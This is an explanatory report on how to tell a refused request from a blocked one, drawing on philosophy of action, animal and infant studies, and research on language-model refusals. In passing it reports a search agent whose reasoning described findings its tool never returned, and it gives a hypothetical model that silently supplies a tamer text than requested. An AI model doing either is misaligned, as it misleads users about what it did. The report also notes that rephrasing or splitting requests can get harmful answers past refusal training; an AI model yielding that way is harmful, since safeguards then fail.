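# Blocked or Refused: When a System's Failure to Cooperate Counts as a Choice

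## Ways a request can fail

A request can fail because an obstacle prevents it from being met, or because the one who receives it will not comply. People look for a way round an obstacle, but they argue or bargain with an unwilling person, or take offence. Philosophers of action have long written about this difference, which also matters to political philosophers, linguists and psychologists. Lately the question has extended to programs that take requests in ordinary language. These programs often answer with a sentence declining the request, and it is not obvious whether such a sentence marks a choice. In this report, the requester is whoever makes the request, and the addressee is the person or system it is meant for. A request is blocked when it fails because of something other than the addressee's will.

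In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992) describes a joke that treats a breakdown as a refusal. On a freezing February day, somebody put a handwritten notice on the door of La Halle aux Cuirs, a Paris building where a group of historians of science worked: "The groom is on strike, for God's sake, keep the door closed." The groom was an automatic door-closer that had stopped working. Latour admires the kind that pairs a spring with a hydraulic piston, which stores energy from whoever pushes the door open and releases it slowly, so that the door shuts without slamming.

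Read literally, the notice means that the door-closer is refusing to work. Workers on strike know what their employer wants, could do it today, and hold back on purpose. They also want something, so a good enough offer would bring them back. None of this is true of a door-closer. It did not know that anybody wanted the door shut, and if its piston was leaking, for example, it could not have shut the door. Latour himself asks what a closer could be claiming: "Pension payments? Time off?" A mechanic might have got it working again, but there was nothing to offer it in a negotiation.

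Latour still defends the notice. He complains that sociologists would dismiss it as a "projection" of human behaviour onto a cold technical object, when the closer is already human-shaped in three ways: people made it, it does a porter's job, and it affects how people behave (his own closer was too stiff for his small nephews or his grandmother to get through unaided). He concludes that the notice is "accurate". He has a point about the job, since a historian sitting in the draught is equally cold whether a porter has walked out or a piston has failed. But a strike also requires a worker who could have worked and had a reason not to, and Latour's observations about the closer's origin, function and effects don't show that it was such a worker.

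### Six causes behind one outcome

Anyone who looked at the closer could have found out what was wrong with it, but people whose requests fail often can't find out why. Suppose someone texts a neighbour to ask for a borrowed ladder back by Saturday, and by Sunday the ladder hasn't come back. At least six things may have happened, and each has a counterpart in machines.

| Why the request failed | The ladder | A machine |
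|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | The message went to an old number | Two radio signals collide, and a wireless device never gets the data it was to pass on |
| The addressee did not understand it | The neighbour thought it meant Saturday week | A voice assistant takes a song title for the name of a contact |
| The addressee lacks the ability | The neighbour has a broken wrist | A door-closer has a leaking piston |
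| A third thing prevents the addressee | The ladder is in a shed, and the landlord has changed the lock | A separate filter program deletes an AI model's answer before the user sees it |
| The addressee is unwilling and silent | The neighbour wants to keep the ladder and ignores the message | An AI model supplies a tamer text than the one requested and does not mention the change |
| The addressee is unwilling and says so | The neighbour writes back, "No, I still need it" | A robot meets an order to walk forward with the objection that walking is unsafe |

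The word "unwilling" is provisional in the right-hand column, since whether a machine can be unwilling at all is disputed. In the middle column, every row may look the same to the requester, who gets no ladder and no message. Even an outright "no" looks the same if the reply gets lost.

People tend to assume a motive for this kind of silence. In *The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration*, Cramton (2001) studied thirteen student teams, each spread over two American universities and one abroad, that wrote business plans together by e-mail and online chat. Their 1,649 e-mails showed trouble over the meaning of silence in all thirteen teams, and serious trouble in six. One student, Paul, used a mailing list that left out his teammate Don and included a stranger, so Don received none of Paul's six detailed messages. When Don then proposed a different chat room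 from the one Paul had spent hours finding, Paul attributed it to resentment. Don had every reason to think Paul had done no work. Even after Paul found the error, corrected the list and offered to forward the old messages, he still believed Don had deliberately ignored him. In another team, the Portuguese members wrote first but got two of the four addresses wrong. The Americans were soon complaining about the silence from Portugal, while the Portuguese were probably wondering why nobody had answered their greeting.

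Cramton looked for episodes of conflict and confusion, so we cannot estimate from these cases how often people mistake a lost message for a snub. The cases do show that people can go on believing they were snubbed even after they learn that the message was lost.

A similar problem arises in ad hoc wireless networks, which have no fixed masts and rely on their devices to pass on data for one another. In *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, Marti, Giuli and colleagues consider a device that agrees to forward data and then fails to. It may be overloaded, broken, what they call selfish (saving its own battery while relying on others to carry its traffic), or malicious (dropping data to disrupt the network). Their remedy works the same way whatever the cause. A program called a watchdog listens for a neighbouring device to retransmit each piece of data. It counts a failure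 if it hears no retransmission within a time limit, and reports the device once the number of failures passes a threshold. The count can be wrong, because colliding signals can drown out a retransmission. A second program then routes data around the reported devices. In simulations with moderate movement and 40% of devices misbehaving, the two programs together raised the network's throughput by 17%.

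In a few places, Marti and colleagues infer motive from a device's behaviour. A device could transmit just strongly enough for the watchdog to hear it but too weakly for the data to reach the next device. That wastes battery and relieves no overload, so only a malicious device would have a reason to do it. Mostly, though, they don't need to know why a device failed to pass on data, because the network usually has another route. Someone who needs a ladder from their only neighbour has no such alternative. Resending the request helps if it was lost, and rewording it helps if it was unclear, but neither will help much if the neighbour means to keep the ladder.

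Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, tried to build these distinctions into a robot. They draw on work on conversation, in which an addressee must pay attention, perceive the utterance, understand its literal meaning, and then understand what the speaker wants before deciding whether to accept or reject the request. They break that decision into five questions for a robot. Does it know how to do the task? Is it physically able to? Can it do so now, given its other goals? Does its role oblige it to? Would doing it violate a norm?

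In Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration, a small humanoid robot stands at the edge of a surface and a person orders it to walk forward. Its sonar finds no support ahead, the software marks the goal as failed, and the robot replies that it cannot do that. The person repeats the order. The software has now stored the fact that support is missing, a rule classes the step as unsafe, and the robot replies that walking is unsafe. Then the person promises to catch the robot and repeats the order, and the robot walks. Its legs and the drop are the same as before. Briggs and Scheutz describe the order as one the robot was "perfectly capable of carrying out", so "cannot" is a poor description of its first response. Whether "will not" is a better one for a machine that follows rules its programmers wrote depends on what a refusal requires.

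### A working definition of refusal

Machine-learning researchers use the word "refusal" broadly. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) apply it whenever a language model declines an instruction or fails to carry it out fully. They separate "cannot" cases, such as a question that nobody could answer, from "should not" cases, such as a request for help with a crime. Their formal test uses only the text of the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's output. An output counts as a refusal if at least a set share of human annotators label it as one. This is a sensible way to sort thousands of outputs, but it cannot separate refusing from being blocked, because an output that claims inability passes the test whether or not the claim is true.

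A narrower definition is needed to separate them. Our working definition is that an addressee refuses a request when it understood the request, could have complied, and had its own reason for not complying. The first condition excludes lost and misread messages. The second excludes the broken wrist and the locked shed. The third excludes a case missing from the table, in which the neighbour read the message and could have brought the ladder round, but forgot.

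This definition does not require the addressee to speak. The neighbour who ignores the message is withholding the ladder, because she could give it and does not. In ordinary English, though, "refuse" usually suggests that somebody said no.

The first questions about the definition concern ability, since nobody can refuse to do what they could not have done. (On one common analysis, being able to do something means that one would tend to succeed if one tried and did not give up.) The next concern refraining, which is intentionally not doing something one could have done. The third topic is responsiveness to reasons, which requires that the conduct change when the considerations for and against it change, as the robot's did when the person promised to catch it. The fourth is choice, and whether responding to reasons is enough for it. The last is the act of saying no, which philosophers of language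 call a speech act, something a speaker does by saying something, as one promises by saying "I promise".

Philosophers dispute whether people who cannot bring themselves to do a thing are able to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, they also disagree about what makes something an action and whether an omission can be one. The entry begins with three cases. A fire acts on the log it burns, a cat stalking a bird acts in some fuller sense, and a long tradition holds that a person protesting an injustice does something that only a rational being can do. A door-closer belongs with the fire. A program that answers in sentences is much harder to place, and even the cat's place is open to argument.

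The phrase "for a reason of its own" raises a difficulty that the American philosopher Donald Davidson made famous. People often have several reasons that would make sense of what they did, but only some of these explain it. The neighbour, for example, might have a broken wrist and also want to keep the ladder. Davidson argued that the reason that explains an action is the one that caused it. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ask what the person would have done if one of the reasons had been absent. In this case, if her wrist had been sound, she would still have kept the ladder, which suggests that she refused. But if she had been glad to give it back, she still could not have done so, which suggests that she was blocked. On the working definition she was blocked, because she could not have complied whatever she wanted.

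### Language models, training and filters

Most of the evidence about machines that decline requests concerns language models. A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. It adds one, then repeats the calculation with the longer text. The results depend on the model's weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections in a large network. Training adjusts these weights. The first stage, called pre-training, exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written by more than 100 experts. Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been specifically trained to handle requests.

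A model learns to decline requests later, in post-training. Developers train it further on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, some of which are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and the training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers also devise attacks meant to extract harmful answers and train the model to decline those too. Von Recum and colleagues point out that little is known about how many refusals the leading companies' training data contain, or of what kinds, because the data are mostly secret. A model trained this way produces a recipe and a refusal to give the recipe by the same process, one piece of a word at a time. A refusal that the model itself outputs is called a model-generated refusal.

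Training of this sort often leaves the ability in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Neither approach would work if the model had lost the relevant knowledge. Other methods target the ability itself. Developers may remove dangerous material from the training data, or use "unlearning" techniques that try to suppress what the model has already learned, although current unlearning techniques are not very robust. If they worked perfectly, a request for the suppressed knowledge would fail for the same reason as the request to the neighbour with the broken wrist.

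A classifier stop occurs when a filter, a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's answer, detects harmful content and blocks it. This can happen even when the model was about to comply or had already done so. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The requester got a message that did not comply in 77% of cases and full or partial compliance in 21%. In the remaining 2%, a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error. Li and colleagues call this last outcome a "maximally bare" refusal and exclude it from their analysis of kinds of refusal because the model had no part in wording it.

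Whether the filter counts as a third thing depends on who the addressee is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, web access and other components. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT has arguably addressed the whole system, including its filters. For a researcher who wants to know what GPT-5 would have answered, the filter is more like the landlord's new lock.

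## How people and animals tell unwilling from unable

Infants who can barely talk already react differently to someone who won't give them a toy and someone who can't. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) tested this at 6, 9, 12 and 18 months in *Unwilling versus unable*. A woman handed each infant toys, but sometimes she was unwilling to give one up and, for instance, teased the infant with it or played with it herself. At other times she was willing but unable, for instance because she accidentally dropped the toy. The infant got no toy in either case, so they could not tell the two apart by the result alone.

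Behne and colleagues looked for signs of impatience, such as reaching for the toy or looking away. At 9, 12 and 18 months, infants were more impatient when the woman was unwilling than when she was unable. The 6-month-olds showed no evidence of a difference. Behne and colleagues concluded that infants begin to understand goal-directed action at around nine months. That understanding would be fairly modest, since an infant would only have to grasp that the woman was trying to hand over the toy in one case and not in the other, not why.

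Three of the same psychologists had already worked on a version for chimpanzees. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004), Call, Hare and colleagues had a person feed fruit to twelve zoo chimpanzees through a small hole in a Plexiglas panel. Now and then the person did not deliver the fruit. In teasing trials the person was unwilling, and held the fruit out but pulled it back before the chimpanzee could take it. In the other trials the person was unable, either because they dropped the fruit (clumsy trials) or because the hole was too small (blocked trials). With no training for the task, the chimpanzees overall produced more behaviours, such as begging, and left the testing station earlier when the person was unwilling than when the person was unable.

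*Unwilling or unable?* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023), a later study of dogs, reports that the chimpanzee results are less clear when the conditions are compared separately. The chimpanzees begged and made demands more often when the person teased them than when the hole was too small, but not significantly more often than when the person was clumsy. They left sooner when teased than when the person was clumsy, but not significantly sooner than when the hole was too small. So neither measure distinguished the unwilling person from both kinds of unable person. With only twelve animals, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

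Researchers have since tried versions of the test on capuchin monkeys, horses, African grey parrots, Tonkean macaques and dogs, and the animals reacted differently to unwilling and unable people each time. Some samples were tiny (six capuchins and three parrots), and the direction of the difference varies. In *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, Canteloup and Meunier (2017) tested how fifteen macaques reacted when a woman withheld food, could not get it past a physical barrier, or was busy with a pebble. After learning of errors in their statistics, they published a *Correction* (2019) withdrawing a claim that the macaques had shown more frustration when the woman was unable than when she was unwilling. Other differences held up. The macaques tried to grab the food more when she was unwilling and begged more when she was unable. They also spent about 47% of the time looking elsewhere when she was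 unable and 32% when she was unwilling, whereas the human infants had looked away more from the unwilling adult.

It is hard to describe all of this as impatience with unwilling people. The tests show that the animals noticed some difference between the two people, but it may not have been a difference in willingness.

### Movements or intentions

Völter and colleagues acknowledge that their results have another possible explanation. Teasing and clumsy people move their hands differently, and a dog may have learned at home that dropped food often ends up in its mouth but food snatched away usually doesn't. Such a dog would wait longer for the clumsy person without any idea of what that person was trying to do. They add that explanations could range from simple association to some understanding of other minds, and that the same range applies to every species tested, including human infants.

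The matched conditions are meant to narrow the possible explanations for any difference in behaviour. In every trial of the dog study, the experimenter sat behind a transparent panel with holes in it and brought a piece of sausage up to a hole. In teasing trials she jerked it back. In clumsy trials she dropped it at the hole, and it rolled down a ramp towards her. In blocked trials a second panel covered the holes, so she pressed the sausage against it and then drew it back as she did when teasing. She repeated the movement for 30 seconds, in silence and with a neutral expression.

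A dog that reacted only to the hand should treat teasing and blocked trials much alike. A dog that reacted only to whether the hole was open should treat teasing and clumsy trials alike, since the hole was open in both. A dog that kept track of the experimenter's willingness should react one way to teasing and another way to both kinds of inability. The table compares the results for 48 pet dogs with those for the chimpanzees.

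| Reaction to teasing | Compared with clumsy trials | Compared with blocked trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees: begging and demanding | No significant difference | More |
| Chimpanzees: leaving | Sooner | No significant difference |
| Dogs: time spent away from the panel | More | Less |
| Dogs: looking away | More often | Less often |
| Dogs: sitting or lying down | More | More |

Only the last row fits the pattern for willingness, and sitting down is ambiguous. The dog may have stopped expecting food, or it may be trying to appease the experimenter or offering a trained behaviour in the hope of a reward.

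Animals that could tell unwilling from unable might still have produced the results in the other rows, because waiting at a sealed hole is of little use even when the person behind it is willing. In blocked trials the dogs spent more time at the sides of the enclosure, where the barrier was only wire mesh and the sausage could in principle have gone through. They may have been looking for a way round the obstacle, although Völter and colleagues note that they may just have been following the smell.

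An earlier experiment, *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (Schünemann, Keller and colleagues, 2021), tested 51 dogs that could walk round the barrier. They went round soonest when the gap was blocked, a little later when the experimenter was clumsy, and latest when the experimenter was teasing. This is the order we would expect if the dogs could tell who wanted to feed them. But they could have relied on the dropped food, which lay within reach on the floor, or on the experimenter's voice, because the experimenter said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when dropping the food.

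Völter and colleagues then ran a second experiment with another 48 dogs, in which one woman always teased and another was always clumsy. They made the two hand movements more alike, and the dogs still stayed away longer from the teaser and sat or lay down more. Afterwards both women stepped out from behind the barrier, and the dogs showed no significant preference for either. 47% went to the clumsy woman first, and when each woman pointed at a different bowl, the dogs chose the clumsy woman's bowl 46% of the time. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the dogs used the hand movements to judge what the women were like, such as whether they were stingy or generous. However, the demonstrations may have been too short to create a preference, especially as both women had also fed the dogs successfully between trials.

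Schünemann and colleagues distinguish intentions-in-action, which guide what somebody is doing now, such as holding out a piece of sausage, from prior intentions, which concern the future, such as a plan to walk the dog tomorrow. The experiments concern intentions-in-action, which an observer can try to read from a movement. A neighbour who has decided to keep a borrowed ladder and ignores messages asking for it back has a prior intention but makes no movement that the sender can see. These experiments give no evidence that an infant or a dog could tell this neighbour from one whose phone was broken.

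Researchers face the same problem when an animal fails a test. Yamamoto (2021), in *“Unwilling” versus “Unable”*, warns them against concluding that an animal can't do something because it doesn't. Wild bonobos almost never use tools to get food, but captive bonobos use a variety of tools without intensive training, so the difference can't be due to a lack of ability. Chimpanzees in another experiment could pick the right tool for a partner out of seven objects, but mostly did so only when the partner asked. In both cases the animals already had the ability and showed it when circumstances changed. The warning also applies to the 6-month-olds, who may have noticed the difference between the two adults without showing it in any way that Behne and colleagues measured. It is less useful for establishing that an animal is unable, because one that never performs in any circumstances might just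 be very consistently unwilling.

### Computers that seem to have minds of their own

Adults are quick to see unwillingness in machines. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) cites an earlier survey in which 79% of people said they scold their computer when it fails to do what they want, and 73% said they curse it. Nicholas Epley, who co-wrote the paper, gives the example of a car in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. Drivers think nothing of the car when it starts, but when it doesn't, "you give it a mind" and get angry with it.

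Waytz and colleagues asked 49 students how often they had problems with their computer or its software, and how far the computer appeared to "have a mind of its own". Students who reported more problems tended to give the computer a higher rating for having a mind, with a correlation of 0.52 (a perfect match would be 1). When 63 other students rated how far their computer behaved as if it had its own beliefs and desires, the correlation was 0.34. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that other things could have produced these correlations. Students who know little about computers, for instance, might both run into more trouble and find the machine more mysterious.

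They therefore ran an experiment that varied only the description of the machine. Thirty-two people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, Clocky would do one or the other, and the description didn't mention any control over which. People then rated from 1 to 7 whether each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the questions literally. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The difference was statistically reliable, but both scores are near the bottom of the scale, so most of these people probably did not think that an alarm clock had free will.

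When Waytz and colleagues asked 39 other people, 62% said that predictable movement was more typical of humans than unpredictable movement, which suggests that the participants had not simply associated unpredictability with human beings. Their explanation starts from effectance motivation, the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. A machine that works as expected leaves little to explain. When a machine does something surprising, its user needs a way to predict what it will do next, and the model that comes most readily to mind is a person, because people know a lot about how desires and beliefs lead to action even if they know nothing about how the machine works.

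Two further results from Waytz and colleagues support this account. People were more inclined to see a mind in something when they had an incentive to predict its behaviour accurately, and thinking of it in human terms made it seem more predictable and understandable. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) later propose that the wish to predict and control draws attention to agency, roughly the capacity to plan and act, while the wish for company draws attention to feelings. If so, someone whose computer has just crashed is more likely to wonder what it is trying to do than what it feels.

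The impression that a machine is stubborn is therefore poor evidence that it is unwilling. In the gadget experiment, people gave the same alarm clock a higher rating when its owner could not control it, and the incentives raised people's ratings without giving the machine any new abilities. So the impression depends partly on the observer's ignorance and needs. It may also point to the wrong machines. A loose cable that cuts out at random is unpredictable but has no reasons. A system that declined the same requests every time, on grounds it could state, would soon become predictable. On this account it should then seem to have less of a mind, although it would be the better candidate for a refusal.

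The impression also differs between people. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people who talked with chatbots built on language models treated them as agents and others did not. Timaite and Castelle conclude that agency is a status people confer on one another, and sometimes on machines, rather than a property inside a system that researchers could measure. They warn that conferring it on machines can help companies escape blame. They are right that researchers can study when people confer this status without first deciding what a machine is. But if agency were only a conferred status, nobody could be wrong about whether a request had been refused, and the student Paul was wrong about his teammate's silence.

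Chatbots, unlike cars and alarm clocks, produce sentences in the first person. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 ChatGPT responses from a public collection, along with answers to 100 prompts of their own, and sorted the human-like features into 17 kinds. One kind, "rights and autonomy claims", belongs to a broader category, exercising autonomy and agency. Their example is a response that begins "As an AI language model, I cannot promote or indulge". Taken literally, this is a statement of inability, but they class it with signs of independence. They describe their coding as a generous interpretation, and ordinary users may well be as generous. Such wording is still better evidence of a choice than a crash is, because it relates to the request, but a system can produce it whatever stopped it from complying.

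### When a search tool comes back empty

AI systems now make requests as well as receive them. A search agent, for example, is a language model that answers a question by querying a search tool, reading the results and searching again if needed. Most search tools return their best matches even when nothing they hold is relevant, so a failed search looks like a successful one. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (October 2026), Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran tested what happens when the tool reports the failure. They took 557 questions, removed the articles needed to answer them from a collection of Wikipedia passages, and gave the questions to seven agents. In one condition, the tool replied that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might not contain the information.

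Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 admitted that they did not know the answer to 23% of these questions on average with the ordinary tool, and 97% with the explicit message. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure rose from 28% to 57%. Two stronger Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, hardly changed (1.4% to 3.2%), because they answered from memory when the search failed. They were right 39% of the time and wrong slightly more often. The agent Search-R1, whose training had never rewarded the answer "unknown", searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong answers after such a message, its written reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned.

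Chandradevan and colleagues say that the tool "refuses", but in the terms used here it is unable, since the passages are missing. None of their five wordings described a tool that had the passages and was withholding them. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of the teasing hand, and it doesn't test whether these agents would treat an unwilling tool differently from an empty one. It does show that wording matters. For Haiku, adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised the share of such answers from 57% to 81%, so part of the effect probably comes from following an instruction. A warning of low confidence placed above the usual irrelevant passages had almost no effect.

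## When being unwilling amounts to being unable

People often say "I can't" when only their own reluctance stops them, as when they are asked to make a wedding speech or pick up a spider. It is hard to call such a request blocked, because the obstacle is the person's own will, or refused, because the person claims to be unable to comply. So we need to know whether reluctance can ever be strong enough to take away an ability.

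In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, the philosopher David Estlund (2011) discusses a scheme, devised by Joseph Carens, in which everyone earns as much as they can and the state then shares the income out equally. Critics of such schemes reply that people are too selfish to work hard on those terms, and that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, a principle known as "ought implies can". Estlund accepts the principle for the sake of argument, and he also accepts that people might never bring themselves to work that hard, but he denies that this would make them unable to.

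On Estlund's analysis, a person can do something if, and only if, they would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up. Philosophers call this a conditional analysis because of the "if they tried". The word "tend" excludes flukes. Someone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt, but people who try don't tend to succeed, so they don't have the ability. The "if" allows people to have abilities they will never use. Estlund imagines a man called Joe who is so uncaring that prior causes guarantee he will never try to help his neighbour. Joe would still tend to succeed if he tried, so he can help her.

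The analysis therefore separates "can't do" from "won't do". A man with a broken wrist can't carry a heavy ladder, because he would fail however long he tried, whereas Joe could help but won't. Estlund calls the difficult cases "can't will". In these, people can't bring themselves to start or continue, though only their own motives stop them. His central claim is that they may still be able to act.

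Estlund's example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish at the side of the road because that is easier than wrapping it and putting it out for collection. Bill does this out of deep selfishness, not because of a phobia, compulsion or illness. He wishes he had more willpower, but he cannot make himself stop. Estlund thinks it would be "silly" for Bill to claim that this frees him from the duty to stop, and most readers will agree. But if Bill has the duty, and nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, then Bill can stop. So people can be unable to bring themselves to do something and still be able to do it. The conditional analysis also implies that Bill can stop, since the rubbish would end up in the right place if he tried and kept at it.

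Suppose a neighbour asks Bill to stop and he carries on. On the working definition he has refused, because he understood her, could have done as she asked, and had his own reason, saving himself the effort. That seems right. Estlund points out that what people can bring themselves to do often depends on the threats and incentives they face. A large fine might well get Bill to take his rubbish to the kerb, but it wouldn't help a man who couldn't do so because of a broken wrist.

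### People who cannot try

The best-known objection to the conditional analysis predates Estlund's paper. In *Cans Without Ifs* (1968), the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he cannot even try to take one. If he did try, he would succeed, because the bowl is in front of him and his arm works. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he can take one, yet it seems plain that he can't.

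The analysis covers only what would happen if a person tried, so it misses anything that prevents them from trying. It counts a man in a deep sleep as able to say his name, because he would have to be awake to try, and if he tried he would tend to succeed. We could add that the person must also be able to try, but then the definition of "able" would contain the word "able". Applying the analysis again to "able to try" doesn't help, because it is hard to say what trying to try would be.

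Some philosophers now treat an ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile if it is disposed to break when struck, and on this view a person has an ability if they are disposed to do the thing when they try. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that the newer view inherits some of the older one's problems because it still defines ability by what happens when a person tries.

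Estlund sets aside cases like Lehrer's. He calls phobias, addictions and compulsions "clinical", and allows that some may really take away an ability. In *Replies to critics* (2020), he defends such exceptions by comparing his analysis with the definition of a compass. A compass is a device that points to magnetic north, and it is still a compass even though it goes wrong near certain rocks and metal objects. This defence is fair if the question is whether ordinary selfishness excuses people from justice. It is less useful for an unfamiliar addressee such as a language model, because nobody knows beforehand whether the effects of its training belong with Bill's selfishness or with the exceptions.

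### Giving up after a real effort

The political philosopher David Wiens challenges the analysis in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice* (2015) by granting it for the sake of argument and asking what "try and not give up" means. It can't mean completing all the steps that lead to the result. Many people cannot do a reverse two-and-a-half somersault from a ten-metre platform because they cannot do a backflip, even though they would manage the dive if they completed every part of it. It also can't mean just repeatedly starting, because a version of Bill who sets off for the communal bin every week but decides halfway there that he can't be bothered would then count as unable to reach it.

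Wiens settles on a good-faith test, by which a person can do something if they would tend to succeed after repeated sincere attempts. His example is two people who want to write a book. Danny writes a few pages, finds after a week that writing is hard, and drops the idea. Claudia, whose prose is impeccable, works for a year before despair and lack of confidence stop her. She starts again with a new idea a couple of years later, and the same thing happens several more times. Wiens says that Danny may well be able to write a book but Claudia can't, even though all she lacks is the right kind of motivation.

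Wiens adds a political case. Maggie lives under a ruthless dictator who would fall if two per cent of the population joined a sustained protest. When she thinks it over calmly, she decides to tell her husband that she opposes the regime. But each time she sits down with him, she thinks of informers and labour camps and says nothing. The same thing happens with her closest friend, and it goes on for years. Wiens concludes that she is unable to organise or join a protest.

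Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, answers that too many people count as unable on this reading. Tal, a lawyer, gives up his practice to write a book and works hard at it for months, but he misses the law and reluctantly goes back. Janna correctly believes that she ought to keep her money out of apartheid South Africa, and she forgoes tens of thousands of dollars before she gives in and invests. Both made a sincere effort, so on Wiens's reading Tal was unable to write the book, and Janna was unable to keep her money out and so had no duty to. Estlund finds neither result believable. He adds that if people gave in to cruel impulses only after an earnest struggle, then on Wiens's reading they would be unable to avoid cruelty, and justice could not forbid it.

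Estlund does accept that fear can destroy an ability. Most people climbing a very high ladder come to rungs they are reluctant to climb, and then to rungs they will not climb. He says they are still able to climb these. Higher up, they may become so frightened that their muscles seize up or they can no longer think straight, and then trying harder would not get them up. In his view, Maggie can speak if she is just very frightened, but not if she has lost her voice or her power to think.

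In *Rejoinder to Estlund* (2016), Wiens says that Tal's case differs from Claudia's. Tal weighed up two careers and came to prefer the law, whereas Claudia still believes, in her calmest moments, that writing the book is the best thing she could do with her life. Wiens does not work out how to amend his definition to separate the two cases. On Janna, he objects that Estlund decides first that she has a duty and then infers that she is able. One could just as easily decide first that she is unable and infer that she has no duty. He suspects the same of Bill, since readers struggle to picture him as anything but a lout who could use the bin.

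This last objection is a good one, because we can't use an argument from what somebody ought to do to determine whether an addressee was able to comply unless we already know its duties. People disagree about whether a machine has any. Wiens also points out that a person might be able to do something only if they would succeed on trying and also have the motivation to try. He does not defend that stricter analysis, so the dispute over the word "able" remains open.

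The contrast between Tal and Claudia is useful however that dispute is settled. If a publisher asks Tal for a book and he goes back to the law instead, he is turning the publisher down for a reason he would stand by. If the publisher asks Claudia and she misses every deadline, it would be odd to say she refused, even if we agree with Estlund that she could have finished. Part of her own mind stopped her, but she was not acting on her view of what she should do.

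### Whether Bill could have changed

Nicholas Southwood's *The Relevance of Human Nature* (2015) objects to a later step in Estlund's argument. Estlund imagines a queue of people behind Bill, all as selfish as he is and all hoping for an exemption. If selfishness doesn't excuse Bill, it doesn't excuse the next person either, and this holds even if the queue contains the whole human race. Southwood agrees that numbers make no difference, but he thinks a trait belongs to human nature only if the person could have done little or nothing in the past to change it. Hardly anyone could bring themselves to turn up naked at the office, for example, but this is due to social norms, and people could become less inhibited by spending time with naturists.

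Suppose that Bill's dumping is human nature in this sense. Even if he had taken anti-dumping classes and read up on the harm he was doing, he would almost certainly still have been unable to bring himself to stop. Southwood thinks it far from obvious that Bill acts wrongly in this case. He adds that real cases must be very rare, since selfish people sometimes change, as Dickens's Scrooge did.

Southwood's argument concerns what Bill ought to do and does not affect what he is physically able to do. Even the unchangeable Bill would get his rubbish to the kerb if he tried and did not give up. A person could therefore be able to comply, and not do so for reasons of their own, without being to blame for having those reasons.

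The past matters in another way in a case that Southwood later raised and Estlund calls Scheming Bill. This Bill arranges for something, perhaps a robot, to stop him from taking his rubbish out, however hard he tries. On collection day he is truly unable to do it. Estlund holds that he did wrong when he set up the scheme. The same goes for requests. If the neighbour asks him on collection day to take his rubbish out, her request is blocked, but by an obstacle he built so that he would never have to comply.

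### "I can do no other"

In 1521 an imperial assembly in the German city of Worms called on Martin Luther to take back what he had written against the Church. He refused, supposedly saying, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Historians doubt that he used those words, but they have become the standard example of a person whose will is fixed. Luther could speak, and if he had tried to say that he recanted, he would have succeeded. So on the conditional analysis he was able to recant. Estlund accepts this and concludes that Luther either did not mean that he was unable to act otherwise or said something untrue.

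The political philosopher Zofia Stemplowska offers a rival account based on incentives rather than trying. In its simplest version, a person can do something if some incentive would make them likely to do it. This counts Bill as able, since he would respond to a big enough reward. But some people would not murder an innocent person for any reward, and nobody thinks this makes them incapable of murder. Stemplowska therefore makes an exception for people who think the act is wrong. Estlund replies that no reward would make him dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, although he would find it easy and has no moral objection to it. So an addressee that no offer would move is not necessarily unable to act, because it may be refusing very firmly.

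Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, called Luther's condition "volitional necessity". A person in this condition cares about something so much that certain actions become unthinkable. One of Frankfurt's examples is a mother who decides, after careful thought, that giving up her child for adoption would be best, but finds when the time comes that she cannot go through with it. Frankfurt contrasts such people with an addict who hates his addiction and is overpowered by a desire he would rather not have. The mother, as Frankfurt understands her, does not want to be able to give up her child. In a passage that Estlund quotes, Frankfurt says that what stops such a person is "in the most authentic sense his own forces".

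The philosopher Bernard Williams describes a similar case in *Moral Incapacity* (1993). A man may consider betraying a friend, think through what it would involve, and conclude, "I can't." He is stating the decision he has reached, not predicting that he would try and fail. If he said he couldn't lift a car, he would be making that kind of prediction, and his inability would be a fact to take into account when deciding what to do.

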